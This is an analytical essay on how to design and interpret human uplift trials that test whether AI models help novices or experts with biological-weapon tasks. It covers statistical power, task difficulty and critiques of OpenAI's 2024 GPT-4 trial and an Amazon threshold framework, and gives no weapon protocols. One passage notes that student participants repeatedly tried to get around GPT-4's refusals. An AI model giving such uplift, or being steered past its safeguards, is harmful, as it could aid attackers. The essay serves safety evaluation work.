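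Righetti's estimates suggest that most biology PhDs still have plenty of room to improve, though sceptics could plausibly argue that the best specialists are already too capable for AI to add much. Chan and colleagues accept that states and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, but argue that even a modest improvement could matter more when it goes to people with specialist staff, private data and advanced equipment.

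False alarms are a harder problem. Biologists want models that speed up their work and AI companies want to sell such models, so almost any strong model will produce some expert uplift, most of it in harmless work. A test that flags every release is useless, so an expert trial has to test whether the model removes a particular obstacle to doing harm. That is much harder than showing that it saves time.

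In the Active Site trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found that AI did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory work. One explanation is that the novices lacked the manual skills. Trained biologists already have these skills, so advocates of expert testing can argue that AI advice may help them with the obstacles that remain.

That prediction is reasonable, but no one appears to have tested it. As of early December 2026, no randomised wet-lab uplift trial with trained biologists seems to have been published. Chan and colleagues' September review of the evidence discusses the novice trial and cites no equivalent for professionals. The closest example it mentions is an AI system for planning gene editing, which junior researchers used in successful experiments, but the review describes no control arm. OpenAI has tested how well a model can improve a standard laboratory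 method for joining pieces of DNA, which shows what the model can contribute but not how much a biologist gains from having it.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether experts gain from AI before novices do. To test this, researchers would have to give successive models to both groups, with comparable tasks, and see whether the experts' gain appeared earlier and by how much. They have rarely done so. OpenAI's 2024 trial included experts and students but only one generation of model, so it could compare the size of their gains but not the timing. Results from separate trials cannot fill this gap because, as Chan and colleagues warn, the existing studies are too different for direct comparison of their uplift estimates.

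Such a series would be slow and expensive, although comparing each expert with their own unaided work could reduce the number of people needed. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, when newer models were already out. Expert results are useful as an early signal only if novices take longer to catch up than the trial takes to run and publish. At the current pace of model improvement, a laboratory trial might report on experts at about the time novices were catching up.

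### Warning levels between the thresholds

Anthropic's rules have no formal step between CB-1, which covers known weapons, and CB-2, which covers novel ones, so even a clear early signal would have no obvious place in them. A proposal published in 2026 would keep both as red lines and add intermediate warning levels.

The reasoning is that, under the current thresholds, it is easier to conclude that a model hasn't crossed one than that it has. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a working weapon from start to finish, so all the evidence is indirect. A company needs evidence covering nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but it need only point to one missing or uncertain step to conclude that the model hasn't. Assessments will therefore lean towards "not crossed", even if everyone involved is honest.

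Anthropic recently judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but introduced protections against novel weapons anyway. The decision was cautious, but no prior commitment required it, and a company under more commercial pressure could have decided differently.

The intermediate levels would track separate obstacles instead of the finished weapon. Their triggers would be things a company can measure, such as how long participants in an uplift trial take to finish, or how much human correction the model's work needs. The company would commit to the margins in advance. Once a trigger went off, the company would have to justify not responding, whereas today those who want more protection have to justify it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* makes a related case for building the means to judge such warnings before they are needed. SecureBio fears a reactive, improvised response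 if a model suddenly becomes dangerous in biology, where risks are harder to observe and measure than in cybersecurity.

The proposal leaves specialists to set the trigger levels, which would be difficult. A trigger based on speed would go off constantly, since speed is what trained people are most likely to gain. A trigger based on a particular obstacle would require agreement about which obstacles stop attackers, and sceptics and people who are worried disagree about that. The idea would still be an improvement if companies published the triggers, because outsiders could then see which result would have changed a decision.

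### People with partial training

One view is that people with intermediate expertise gain most. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts from neighbouring fields might use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly work faster. Chan and colleagues present this as a possibility and cite no trial that compares all these groups.

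Which group AI helps most depends partly on whether the benefit is measured as a risk difference or a risk ratio. In Righetti's model, AI coaching in the laboratory gives biology PhDs a risk difference of 20 percentage points and a risk ratio of 2. For science and engineering graduates, the difference is 10 points and the ratio is 11. For everyone else, the ratio is 10 but the difference is less than one point. These figures are assumptions, not findings, but a real trial could easily produce the same pattern, and each side could then cite whichever measure supported its view.

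For early warning, the most important people to test are those who would need only a little more help to make a working biological weapon, as may have been true of Aum's scientists. They are also more numerous than specialists and easier to recruit. A trial of people with master's degrees, or of doctoral biologists outside their own field, would probably detect a dangerous improvement sooner than a trial of beginners, and it would avoid the ceiling effect that makes specialists hard to test.

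## Matching tasks, difficulty and outcome measures to participants

Researchers can recruit the right people and still miss a real gain if the task is too hard or too easy for them. The two hypotheses therefore need different tasks, working times and scoring methods.

### What each hypothesis requires

A trial of the barrier-lowering hypothesis needs an established procedure that trained people carry out reliably and most novices fail. Established procedures are also easier to score, because an instrument can usually show whether they worked. In the Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants received the goal of each task but not the method, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff then measured each sample against a numerical standard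 without knowing which arm it came from.

Completion is the most important outcome, since an unfinished procedure usually produces nothing. But few novices finish hard laboratory work, and completion was low in both arms of the Active Site trial, so researchers also need to record how far each participant got.

Novices need a lot of time because they have to learn the vocabulary, the techniques and how to recover from mistakes. A short deadline mostly tests how fast they learn. Active Site gave its participants 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Readers of company reports often can't tell how long participants had. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and one complained that they couldn't tell whether participants had worked for a day or a week. The risk of a long study is that control participants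 get more chances to use a chatbot at home or pick up tips from the other arm.

A novice trial also needs a reference point, which researchers can get by giving the same task to trained people without AI. If AI raises novices' success from 5% to 10% but trained technicians manage 80%, most of the barrier remains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, compares its novices' performance with that of experts.

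An established procedure is nearly useless for testing the ceiling-raising hypothesis, because experts can already do it. Experts need an open-ended problem, or one whose solution nobody has published. If the solution is public, the control arm can look it up and the model may have memorised it, so the trial provides little evidence about new work. Esvelt avoided this problem by using an unpublished report as an answer key that participants couldn't find.

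Experts who would all pass a task can still differ in how well and how quickly they do it, so studies of experts should measure quality, novelty and time saved. Novelty is the hardest of these to score, and graders may find little of it in anyone's work, as happened with innovation scores in OpenAI's trial. Graders can agree on errors more easily, which is one advantage of Anthropic's practice of counting critical failures. These are errors that would each be enough to make a whole procedure fail.

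The graders have to know more than the participants, because a grader can't catch a mistake she would have made herself. Such graders are easy to find when the participants are novices. When the participants are specialists, the few people who know more may well recognise their work.

| | Barrier-lowering | Ceiling-raising |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices | PhD-level generalists or specialists |
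| Task | Established procedure | Open-ended or unpublished problem |
| Difficulty | Most untrained people fail without AI | Many experts fall short without AI |
| Main outcomes | Completion and partial progress | Quality, novelty and time saved |
| Working time | Weeks, for laboratory work | Enough for original work |
| Reference point | Trained people without AI | The best existing work |
| Scoring | Often an instrument reading | Graders more expert than the participants |

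When graders disagree, a trial needs more participants to detect the same effect. If a share $R$ of the variation in scores (the reliability) reflects real differences in quality and the rest is grading noise, the trial needs $1/R$ times as many participants as it would with perfect grading. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests a minimum reliability of about 0.7, which would mean 43% more participants. If experts agree much less about novelty, with a reliability of 0.4 for example, the trial would need two and a half times as many. Averaging several grades for each answer offsets some of this increase.

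These difficulties help explain why novice trials came first. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a post by one of the Active Site trial's organisers, who expects studies of expert teams working on novel designs to be substantially harder. Expert teams are harder to recruit, success in new research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight because it could itself be dangerous. The organiser calls for researchers to start piloting expert studies now.

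### One gain that looks like two

The arithmetic of the early-warning argument, with skill $s$, help from AI $c$ and task difficulty $d$, can also show how much the choice of task matters. This time, let the chance of success rise gradually instead of jumping from zero to certainty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s + c - d)}}$$

This is the logistic function, which gives a 50% chance of success when skill plus help equals difficulty. The chance rises towards 100% as the task gets easier and falls towards zero as it gets harder. Exam designers use the same formula, known as the Rasch model, to put test questions and students on a single scale.

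Suppose novices have a skill of −2, experts have a skill of +2, and AI adds 1 to both. The last column of the table shows how many people a trial would need in each arm to detect the gain.

| Task | Group | Without AI | With AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (−2) | Novices | 50% | 73% | 23 points | 1.5 | 66 |
| Easy (−2) | Experts | 98% | 99% | 1 point | 1.01 | 1,500 |
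| Middle (0) | Novices | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 | 106 |
| Middle (0) | Experts | 88% | 95% | 7 points | 1.1 | 229 |
| Hard (+2) | Novices | 1.8% | 4.7% | 3 points | 2.6 | 570 |
| Hard (+2) | Experts | 50% | 73% | 23 points | 1.5 | 66 |

The model helps novices and experts equally, but a team that used only the easy task would probably report that AI helps novices and does nothing for experts. This is a ceiling effect, since experts can barely improve on 98%. A team that used only the hard task would probably report the reverse because of a floor effect, since nearly all novices fail even with help.

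In the table, a model that gives everyone the same help produces larger gains for novices on routine tasks and for experts on complex ones. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (2025) argues that AI has this pattern of effects because experts are already near the top on routine tasks, and novices can't tell good output from plausible errors on complex ones. This popular explanation may well be true, but the pattern alone isn't evidence that judgement matters.

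Lenient grading can also cause ceiling effects. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, tested whether training people to treat AI as a partner improved their work. On one task, 68% of participants scored 20 out of 20, and an analysis of the scores found no significant effect. An exploratory analysis of whether participants achieved a top result suggested that the training roughly doubled their odds of doing so. The language model that graded the work gave an average of 17.3, while human raters gave 11.8 and used more of the scale. The analysis of scores alone could easily have led to the conclusion that the training did nothing, although the task and the grader left little room for improvement.

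### Differences and ratios

On the hard task, the risk ratio is larger for novices (2.6 versus 1.5), while the risk difference is larger for experts (23 points versus 3). Both results are correct, but the difference is the relevant measure for estimating how many attacks AI would add, as in the arithmetic on novices and PhDs. The ratio can give that number only if the baseline is also known.

The ratio is more useful for extrapolating from a study task to a real one. Novices might succeed 12% of the time on a safe practice task but only 0.1% on a real weapon project. If AI raised the first rate by 15 points, expecting the second to rise by a similar factor would still be a guess, but a far more plausible one than expecting another 15-point rise.

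The odds ratio is the measure that stays constant in the worked example. AI multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.7 in every row of the table. But readers often mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio, and an odds ratio of 2.7 can describe a rise from 50% to 73% as well as one from 1.8% to 4.7%. The odds ratio also may not be constant in real data.

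Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure of harmful uplift, because it is easy to understand and has no units, which allows comparison across tasks. They suggest planning trials around the smallest ratio that would be a safety concern, and give 5 as an example. But a ratio of 5 is impossible if the control arm succeeds more than a fifth of the time. On the hard task in the worked example, experts succeed 50% of the time without AI, so their ratio could not exceed 2 even if every expert succeeded with AI.

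For graded work, the ratio also depends on where the scale starts. A rise from 4 to 6 on a scale of 0 to 10 is a ratio of 1.5. On a scale of 1 to 11, the same improvement would be from 5 to 7, a ratio of 1.4.

The ratio becomes infinite when someone in the AI arm succeeds and nobody in the control arm does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has let people do something they couldn't do before. In a small trial, this can easily happen by chance. If the true success rate is 5% in both arms and each arm has 20 people, there is a 36% chance that nobody in the control arm succeeds. About 23% of such trials would produce an infinite ratio even though the model had no effect.

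The simplest protection is to publish each arm's success rate with confidence intervals, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report uplift separately for each level of expertise, with separate measures of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. That would make it harder to present a gain in one group, or at one stage, as a general result.

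### The number of participants

Difficulty also determines how many people a trial needs. The usual approximation for the number in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates without and with AI. The two constants give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there isn't one. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430 people per arm, but telling 50% from 73% takes only about 66.

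Most uplift studies are too small to detect modest effects. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two arms, a study can detect a rise in success rate from 50% to about 75%, or from 5% to about 23%.

Experts on trial design recommend even larger samples, but for different reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues worry most about missing a dangerous model and recommend 95% power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more weight on avoiding false alarms in a young field. It recommends claiming a new effect only if a result that strong would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. Either change raises the required sample from 430 to over 700, and both together raise it to about 1,090. Vaccaro and colleagues' priority makes more sense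 for decisions about safeguards, where missing a dangerous model seems the worse error, but it is less clear which error is worse for a general scientific claim about AI and skill.

The Active Site trial had less statistical power than planned because far fewer participants completed the core sequence of tasks than expected. From pilot data, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete it. At those rates, 75 people per arm would give 90% power in a one-sided test for a benefit from AI. At the control arm's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

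Adding hundreds more participants is possible but expensive. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. According to METR's post, most of the cost was fixed, and the main shortage was of people able to run such studies.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, conclude that statistical testing doesn't make sense for this kind of study. Their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had only ten participants, all staff without laboratory experience. In their view, people and conditions vary too much, and researchers would learn more by recording each mistake and how the person responded to it. Watching volunteers in early tests showed, for example, that an AI model kept telling them to press a red button the equipment didn't have, a problem that a success rate would miss.

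Such observations help explain why a model fails, but they can't show whether people do better with the model than without it, which a company has to judge before release. A trial can do both, as long as readers know what effects it could have detected. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, asks companies to say what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the power to show.

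A result that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance the largest gain they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. On a task that almost everyone fails, this test also requires a very large trial if that limit is small.

### Setting the difficulty

Since difficulty has so much influence, it makes sense to test it in a pilot first, but pilots are small and give imprecise estimates. If none of ten volunteers finishes a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the pilot and expert advice made the protocols look much easier for novices than they were. Specialists and superforecasters also overestimated completion, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. Growing cells, however, was much easier for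 beginners than the researchers had assumed, even though biologists usually learn it from a mentor.

In the study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, three of the five control participants completed the three-day procedure within two attempts, so the task left little room for improvement. Staff had also helped participants who were stuck, which makes it hard to say how easy the task was. The researchers recommend choosing a task with high "resolution", meaning that very few or no control participants can complete it.

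A hard task that few or no novices can complete unaided works well if the model is expected to help a great deal. If nobody succeeds without AI and 20% succeed with it, a few dozen people per arm will show the difference. Such a task is a poor choice for detecting a modest gain, since the hard task in the worked example would need 570 novices per arm. When nobody knows how much the model helps, a task that 10% to 30% of novices can complete unaided is a safer choice.

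Researchers who can't find the right difficulty can use an easy, a medium and a hard task, so that each group has at least one on which it can show improvement. If novices and experts share some tasks, researchers can also estimate everyone's skill on one scale, as exam designers do. Extra tasks take time, though, from hours for a written task to weeks for some laboratory tasks, and tired participants may do badly on the last one whatever help they have. Some of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed want a shared library of tasks so that each team doesn't have to start from scratch.

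Another remedy is to record whether participants reached intermediate milestones as well as whether they finished. Hong and colleagues did this, but they placed their milestones fairly late in each task, so the milestones didn't separate people who made real early progress from those who barely started. They then divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and recorded the furthest step each person completed.

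To analyse those steps, they used an ordinal model, which treats progress as an ordered series of stages. For a person in arm $T$ (0 for control, 1 for AI), the model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{reaching step } k)}{P(\text{not reaching step } k)} = \beta T - \theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is how hard it is to get as far as step $k$, and $\beta$ is the benefit of AI. Because there is a single $\beta$ for all the steps, everyone's progress contributes to the estimate, including that of people who never came close to finishing.

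Recording how far each participant gets, rather than only whether they finish, can greatly reduce the sample a study needs. In the worked example's hard task, about 3% of novices finish. If the other 97% are spread evenly over four earlier stages, and AI multiplies the odds of getting further by 2.7 at every stage, a standard formula gives about 50 people per arm instead of 570.

The ordinal model assumes that AI helps equally at every stage. An AI model that is good at finding the right materials but useless for the manual work would improve early progress and leave completion unchanged. The ordinal model would average the two into a positive overall effect, $\beta$, which a reader might take to mean that more people will finish. A milestone is good evidence about danger only if the people who reach it have a real chance of completing the remaining steps.

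Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. A novice who spoils the first step gets a fresh sample and goes on to the next. Everyone then contributes data on each part, and the researchers can see where AI helps. But this design doesn't measure the chance of completing the whole procedure, since people in the real world don't get a fresh sample whenever they fail.

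Speed is a useful outcome measure for experts who would all finish anyway, but researchers have to decide how to count people who never finish. Leaving them out would make an arm with many failures look fast. Hong and colleagues compared the average time participants went without a success during the eight-week study, counting anyone who never succeeded as eight weeks.

### Testing whether novices and experts differ

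The most direct way to compare the hypotheses is to put novices and experts in the same trial and randomly assign half of each group to use AI. With this two-by-two design, researchers can test whether one group gains more from AI than the other. Statisticians call this difference in gains an interaction.

A common mistake is to test each group separately and conclude that AI helps only the group with a statistically significant gain. Suppose experts gain 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 19, and novices gain 6 points, with an interval from −3 to 15. Only the experts' gain is statistically significant, but the difference between the gains is 4 points, with an interval from −9 to 17, so the trial doesn't establish which group gained more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore tells researchers to test the difference between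 the groups' gains (the interaction).

That test needs about four times the sample of a test for an overall effect of the same size. Suppose scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and a trial has $N$ people. The variance of the overall gain, with half of the people in each arm, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

while the difference between the two groups' gains depends on four cells of $N/4$ people each, so its variance is

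$$4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4} = \frac{16\sigma^2}{N}$$

A trial that needs 126 people to detect an overall gain of half a standard deviation needs about 504, half of them experts, to detect an equally large difference between novices' and experts' gains. The real difference is probably smaller than the overall gain. If it is half the size, the trial needs about 2,000 people, 16 times the original 126.

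Whether novices or experts appear to gain more from AI also depends on the measure. In the worked example, AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same amount, so the odds ratio is the same for both groups. But when gains are measured by risk difference, experts gain 20 percentage points more than novices on the hard task, and novices gain 22 points more than experts on the easy one. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the data and use more than one level of difficulty.

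Vaccaro and colleagues would add a condition in which the AI works alone. This needs no extra participants on written tasks, but on laboratory tasks the AI would need a robot to do the physical work. The condition can show whether people's skill adds anything to what the AI does alone. The early-warning argument for testing experts assumes that it does.

### Testing experts against themselves

Experts are scarce, and they differ from one another much more than novices do. Two postdoctoral researchers with the same degree may have spent ten years on entirely different techniques. In a study with 15 experts per arm, one exceptional person can therefore change the result.

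In a crossover design, each expert does one task with AI and another, equally difficult task without it, in random order. Each person serves as their own control, so differences between people largely cancel out. If participants' two scores have a correlation of 0.7, a crossover trial needs about 19 people to detect a gain of half a standard deviation, while an ordinary trial with separate groups needs 126.

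The weakness is carry-over, meaning that what people do in the first half affects them in the second. Let $\tau$ be the true gain from AI, $\pi$ the benefit of having practised once, and $\lambda$ any lasting effect of having used AI. The table shows how much each adds to a person's score.

| Order | First task | Second task | Score with AI minus score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | $\tau$ | $\pi + \lambda$ | $\tau - \pi - \lambda$ |
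| AI second | $0$ | $\tau + \pi$ | $\tau + \pi$ |

Averaging the estimates from the two orders gives $\tau - \lambda/2$, where $\tau$ is the effect of AI and $\lambda$ is the carry-over. The practice effect cancels out, but half of the carry-over remains. If AI raises scores by 10 points and people retain 6 points' worth of what it taught them, the estimated gain will be only 7 points.

In crossover drug trials, researchers can wait until the first drug has left the body, but people can't unlearn what a model told them. Using AI may also make people worse at working alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. If AI use does make people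 worse at working alone, a crossover trial will overstate the gain from AI.

Using two unrelated tasks in a crossover trial reduces carry-over but makes it harder to match their difficulty. Half the experts should do each task with AI, so that a difference in difficulty doesn't look like an effect of the model. Even with unrelated tasks, an expert who has learned to question a model well, or has lost confidence after a bad first task, carries that into the second. A crossover trial is probably still the best option for specialists, because the alternative is often a parallel trial far too small to detect an effect.

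Researchers could avoid carry-over from AI by having everyone work without it first. But the gain they measure would then be $\tau + \pi$, the effect of the model plus the effect of practice, and they couldn't separate the two.

### Plans from scratch and plans revised

This problem affects part of *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. The researchers tested 527 non-experts on written plans for hypothetical attacks. They distinguish generative uplift, the gain when people use the model to make a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, the gain when they use it to improve a plan they already have.

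There were three groups of participants. The first planned without the model for six hours, then returned on a second day to revise with it for four more. The second planned without the model and did not revise, and the third had the model from the start. To measure generative uplift, Gupta and colleagues compared the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. To measure revisionist uplift, they compared each revised plan in the first group with the same person's original.

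No group revised a plan without the model, so revisionist uplift includes the benefit of four extra hours, a night's rest and a second look at the plan. A fourth group that revised with only the internet would have separated these benefits from the effect of the model, but it would have required about 45 more people in each of the four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

In the framework, the researchers set criteria for who takes part, what the plans must cover, and how much improvement counts. Biology participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the field, which makes them similar to OpenAI's student-level participants. Graders didn't know who had used the model. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan, and another stepped in when their scores were far apart. They judged each stage as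 if the earlier ones had succeeded, so an early mistake didn't lower all the later scores.

To count as material uplift, a gain had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both generative and revisionist uplift. Only the radiological domain met these criteria. Amazon then added safeguards and found in a retest that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Biology showed the least uplift. In at least one domain, generative and revisionist uplift were significant in opposite directions, which is a good reason to measure both.

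The 10% rule has its own floor problem. Graders estimated each plan's chance of success from 0 to 100%, so a gain had to be at least 10 percentage points to count. The technical graders gave biology plans made with the model an average of only 7% for delivering a weapon, so the gain on that measure would have been too small even if plans made without the model had scored zero. Biology could still have qualified on other measures, such as accuracy or completeness.

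Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no relevant training because they thought such people couldn't act on a model's instructions, but novice trials exist to test whether that is true. They also excluded skilled people, partly because they thought existing ability would inflate the measured uplift. A randomised comparison would avoid this because skilled people would be in both arms. A ceiling effect, which would make the uplift look smaller, is a more likely problem. Their better reason for excluding skilled people is that most companies' rules are about whether a model newly enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat. This reason fits thresholds such as CB-1 but not those for novel weapons.

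The distinction between helping people produce a plan and helping them improve one may matter even more in a trial with experts. Novices mostly need help producing a plan, while trained biologists often have one and want to know what is wrong with it. Under the Amazon rule, a model that didn't help people starting from scratch wouldn't count as giving material uplift, however much it improved existing plans.

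## Trials that tested novices and experts side by side

Few trials have given novices and experts the same tasks. The best-known ones date from 2024 and tested models that companies have long since replaced. The trials still matter because they are most of the direct evidence on which group gains more from AI, and people on both sides of the argument have used them.

### OpenAI's students and biologists

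OpenAI's trial, published in January 2024, came closest to the two-by-two design. It had 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 student-level participants. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet, so each of the four cells had 25 people. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Everyone worked alone and did all five in random order. They had up to five hours but typically took about three, and two of the 100 failed to finish.

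A virologist from Gryphon scored the written answers without knowing who had used the model. Another expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. Answers received scores from 1 to 10 for accuracy (including all the key steps), completeness (including the details needed to carry out those steps), and innovation (finding a new approach). OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult they found each task.

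| Measure | Change with GPT-4, experts | Change with GPT-4, students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time taken | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
| Self-rated difficulty | No significant change | No significant change |

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

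The averages suggest that experts gain more, but the accuracy rubric makes them hard to interpret. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it, since a real project would have failed at that point. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. Correcting one error could therefore add several points. An average gain of 0.88 could mean that every expert did slightly better, or that one in five gained about four and a half points and the rest gained nothing, and these results would have very different implications for danger.

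Very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except ideation, although in principle only a 10 meant that someone had completed the step. OpenAI therefore used 8 as its level of concern. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not significant. Most of the measured gain was therefore in answers that still had gaps.

Innovation scores were low in every group. OpenAI suggested that participants had stuck to well-known techniques because those were enough for the tasks. The tasks didn't require new ideas, so the trial couldn't show whether GPT-4 helped experts come up with them.

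On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 scored as well as experts with only the internet, which supporters of the barrier-lowering hypothesis can cite as evidence. However, the students' average gain across the five tasks was only a quarter of a point, so the experts probably weren't far ahead on those two tasks to begin with, perhaps partly because most of them were working outside their own specialities.

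### Different models for different groups

A more basic problem with comparing the groups is that experts and students used different versions of GPT-4. Only the experts had the helpful-only version, which OpenAI called research-only. OpenAI gave the students the standard version because it considered the research-only version too sensitive for anyone but vetted experts, who worked under supervision at a secure site with their phones confiscated.

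The students in the AI arm spent a lot of time trying to get around the model's refusals. A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of their conversations (30) and about 1% of the experts' (3). When OpenAI had GPT-4 classify the responses instead, it found problems in 28 of the students' and 17 of the experts', a much smaller gap. Both counts include a few technical errors, so it is unclear exactly how much the refusals hindered the students.

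The two versions differed in more than refusals. In a small sample of conversations, the research-only model wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more numbers and was more willing to cite sources, some of them invented. A longer list is more likely to include items that earn points on the rubric. OpenAI wondered whether the rise in completeness reflected better answers or just more text, since a person searching the web doesn't write down every detail they find. Any such effect would have inflated the experts' scores more than the students'.

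The gap between the two groups' gains therefore mixes at least two things:

$$0.88 - 0.25 = (\text{effect of expertise}) + (\text{effect of the unrestricted model})$$

OpenAI's results can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the unrestricted model. If that model raised anyone's score by 0.63 points more than the standard version did, expertise made no difference. If it raised scores by a full point more, students would have gained more than experts from the same model. OpenAI could have told the two effects apart by giving some experts the standard version, which would have posed no extra security risk, but with 25 people per group it had no experts to spare.

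Other differences between the groups also complicate the comparison. About half the students used language models every day outside the trial, while very few experts did. This might have favoured the students, although OpenAI found no link between experience with models and accuracy. In a sample of only ten responses from each group, OpenAI noticed that the experts asked more detailed questions, which is a plausible way for knowledge to increase the benefit of a model. The students also had more training than OpenAI had intended, which made them poor stand-ins for novices. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts.

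Even without any of these problems, the gap would probably be too small to distinguish from chance. The uncertainty in a difference between two gains is about $\sqrt{2}$ times the uncertainty in one gain, if scores vary equally in both groups. Write $z$ for a result divided by its standard error, so that a value above 1.96 is significant at the usual level. Then

$$z_{\text{gap}} = \frac{0.63}{\sqrt{2}\times 0.88}\; z_{\text{experts}} \approx 0.51\, z_{\text{experts}}$$

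The experts' own gain would need a $z$ of about 3.9 for the gap between their gain and the students' to reach 1.96. A gain that strong would remain significant even after a correction for 50 tests, but OpenAI reported that the experts' gain was not significant after correction. The trial is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 helped experts more than students.

### The dispute over significance

The trial's evidence that GPT-4 helped the experts at all is stronger than OpenAI's summary suggested. OpenAI tested every measure on every task for each group, for a total of 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about two or three of these would look significant even if the model did nothing. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50, a result was significant only if chance would produce one that strong no more than once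 in 1,000 times. With 25 people per arm, a trial that strict has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. A single test at the 5% level would have had the same chance of detecting a gain of 0.7 standard deviations.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction is for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. In his view, OpenAI needed only one test because it had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He also noted that the AI arm was ahead in nine of the ten accuracy comparisons (five tasks for each of two groups), and that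 failing to find significance with 25 people per cell doesn't prove there is no effect.

Marcus is right about the main question, with one reservation. Three of OpenAI's five measures (innovation, time and difficulty) showed no effect. Choosing accuracy because it came out well would be a mild form of the fishing for significant results that the correction for multiple comparisons is meant to prevent. Accuracy was the natural measure to choose in advance, though, and Marcus himself proposed a larger trial of experts with a single test fixed beforehand.

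Marcus overinterpreted some of the numbers. On formulation, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level of concern, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and he described this as experts being four times more likely to succeed. If GPT-4 had no effect and five of the 50 experts were going to reach that level anyway, at least four of the five would land in the AI arm about 17% of the time. He also observed that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 25 people did all five tasks, so the AI arm would lead on every task if it happened to include a few more able biologists. He also suggested that the non-experts were less of a worry because few of them reached the threshold, without accounting for their weaker model.

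OpenAI shared part of his concern. It wrote that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, but that in tests of a model's danger a false negative could do much more harm, because the tests are meant to give a warning. It is strange, then, that OpenAI used one of the strictest corrections available, when it could have set a looser standard for raising the alarm and accepted some false alarms.

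One forum post about the trial was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although OpenAI had reported a possible mild effect that its sample was too small to confirm. The post itself was more careful, and noted that the standard model's safeguards had probably led OpenAI to underestimate how much GPT-4 could help students.

### RAND's red teams

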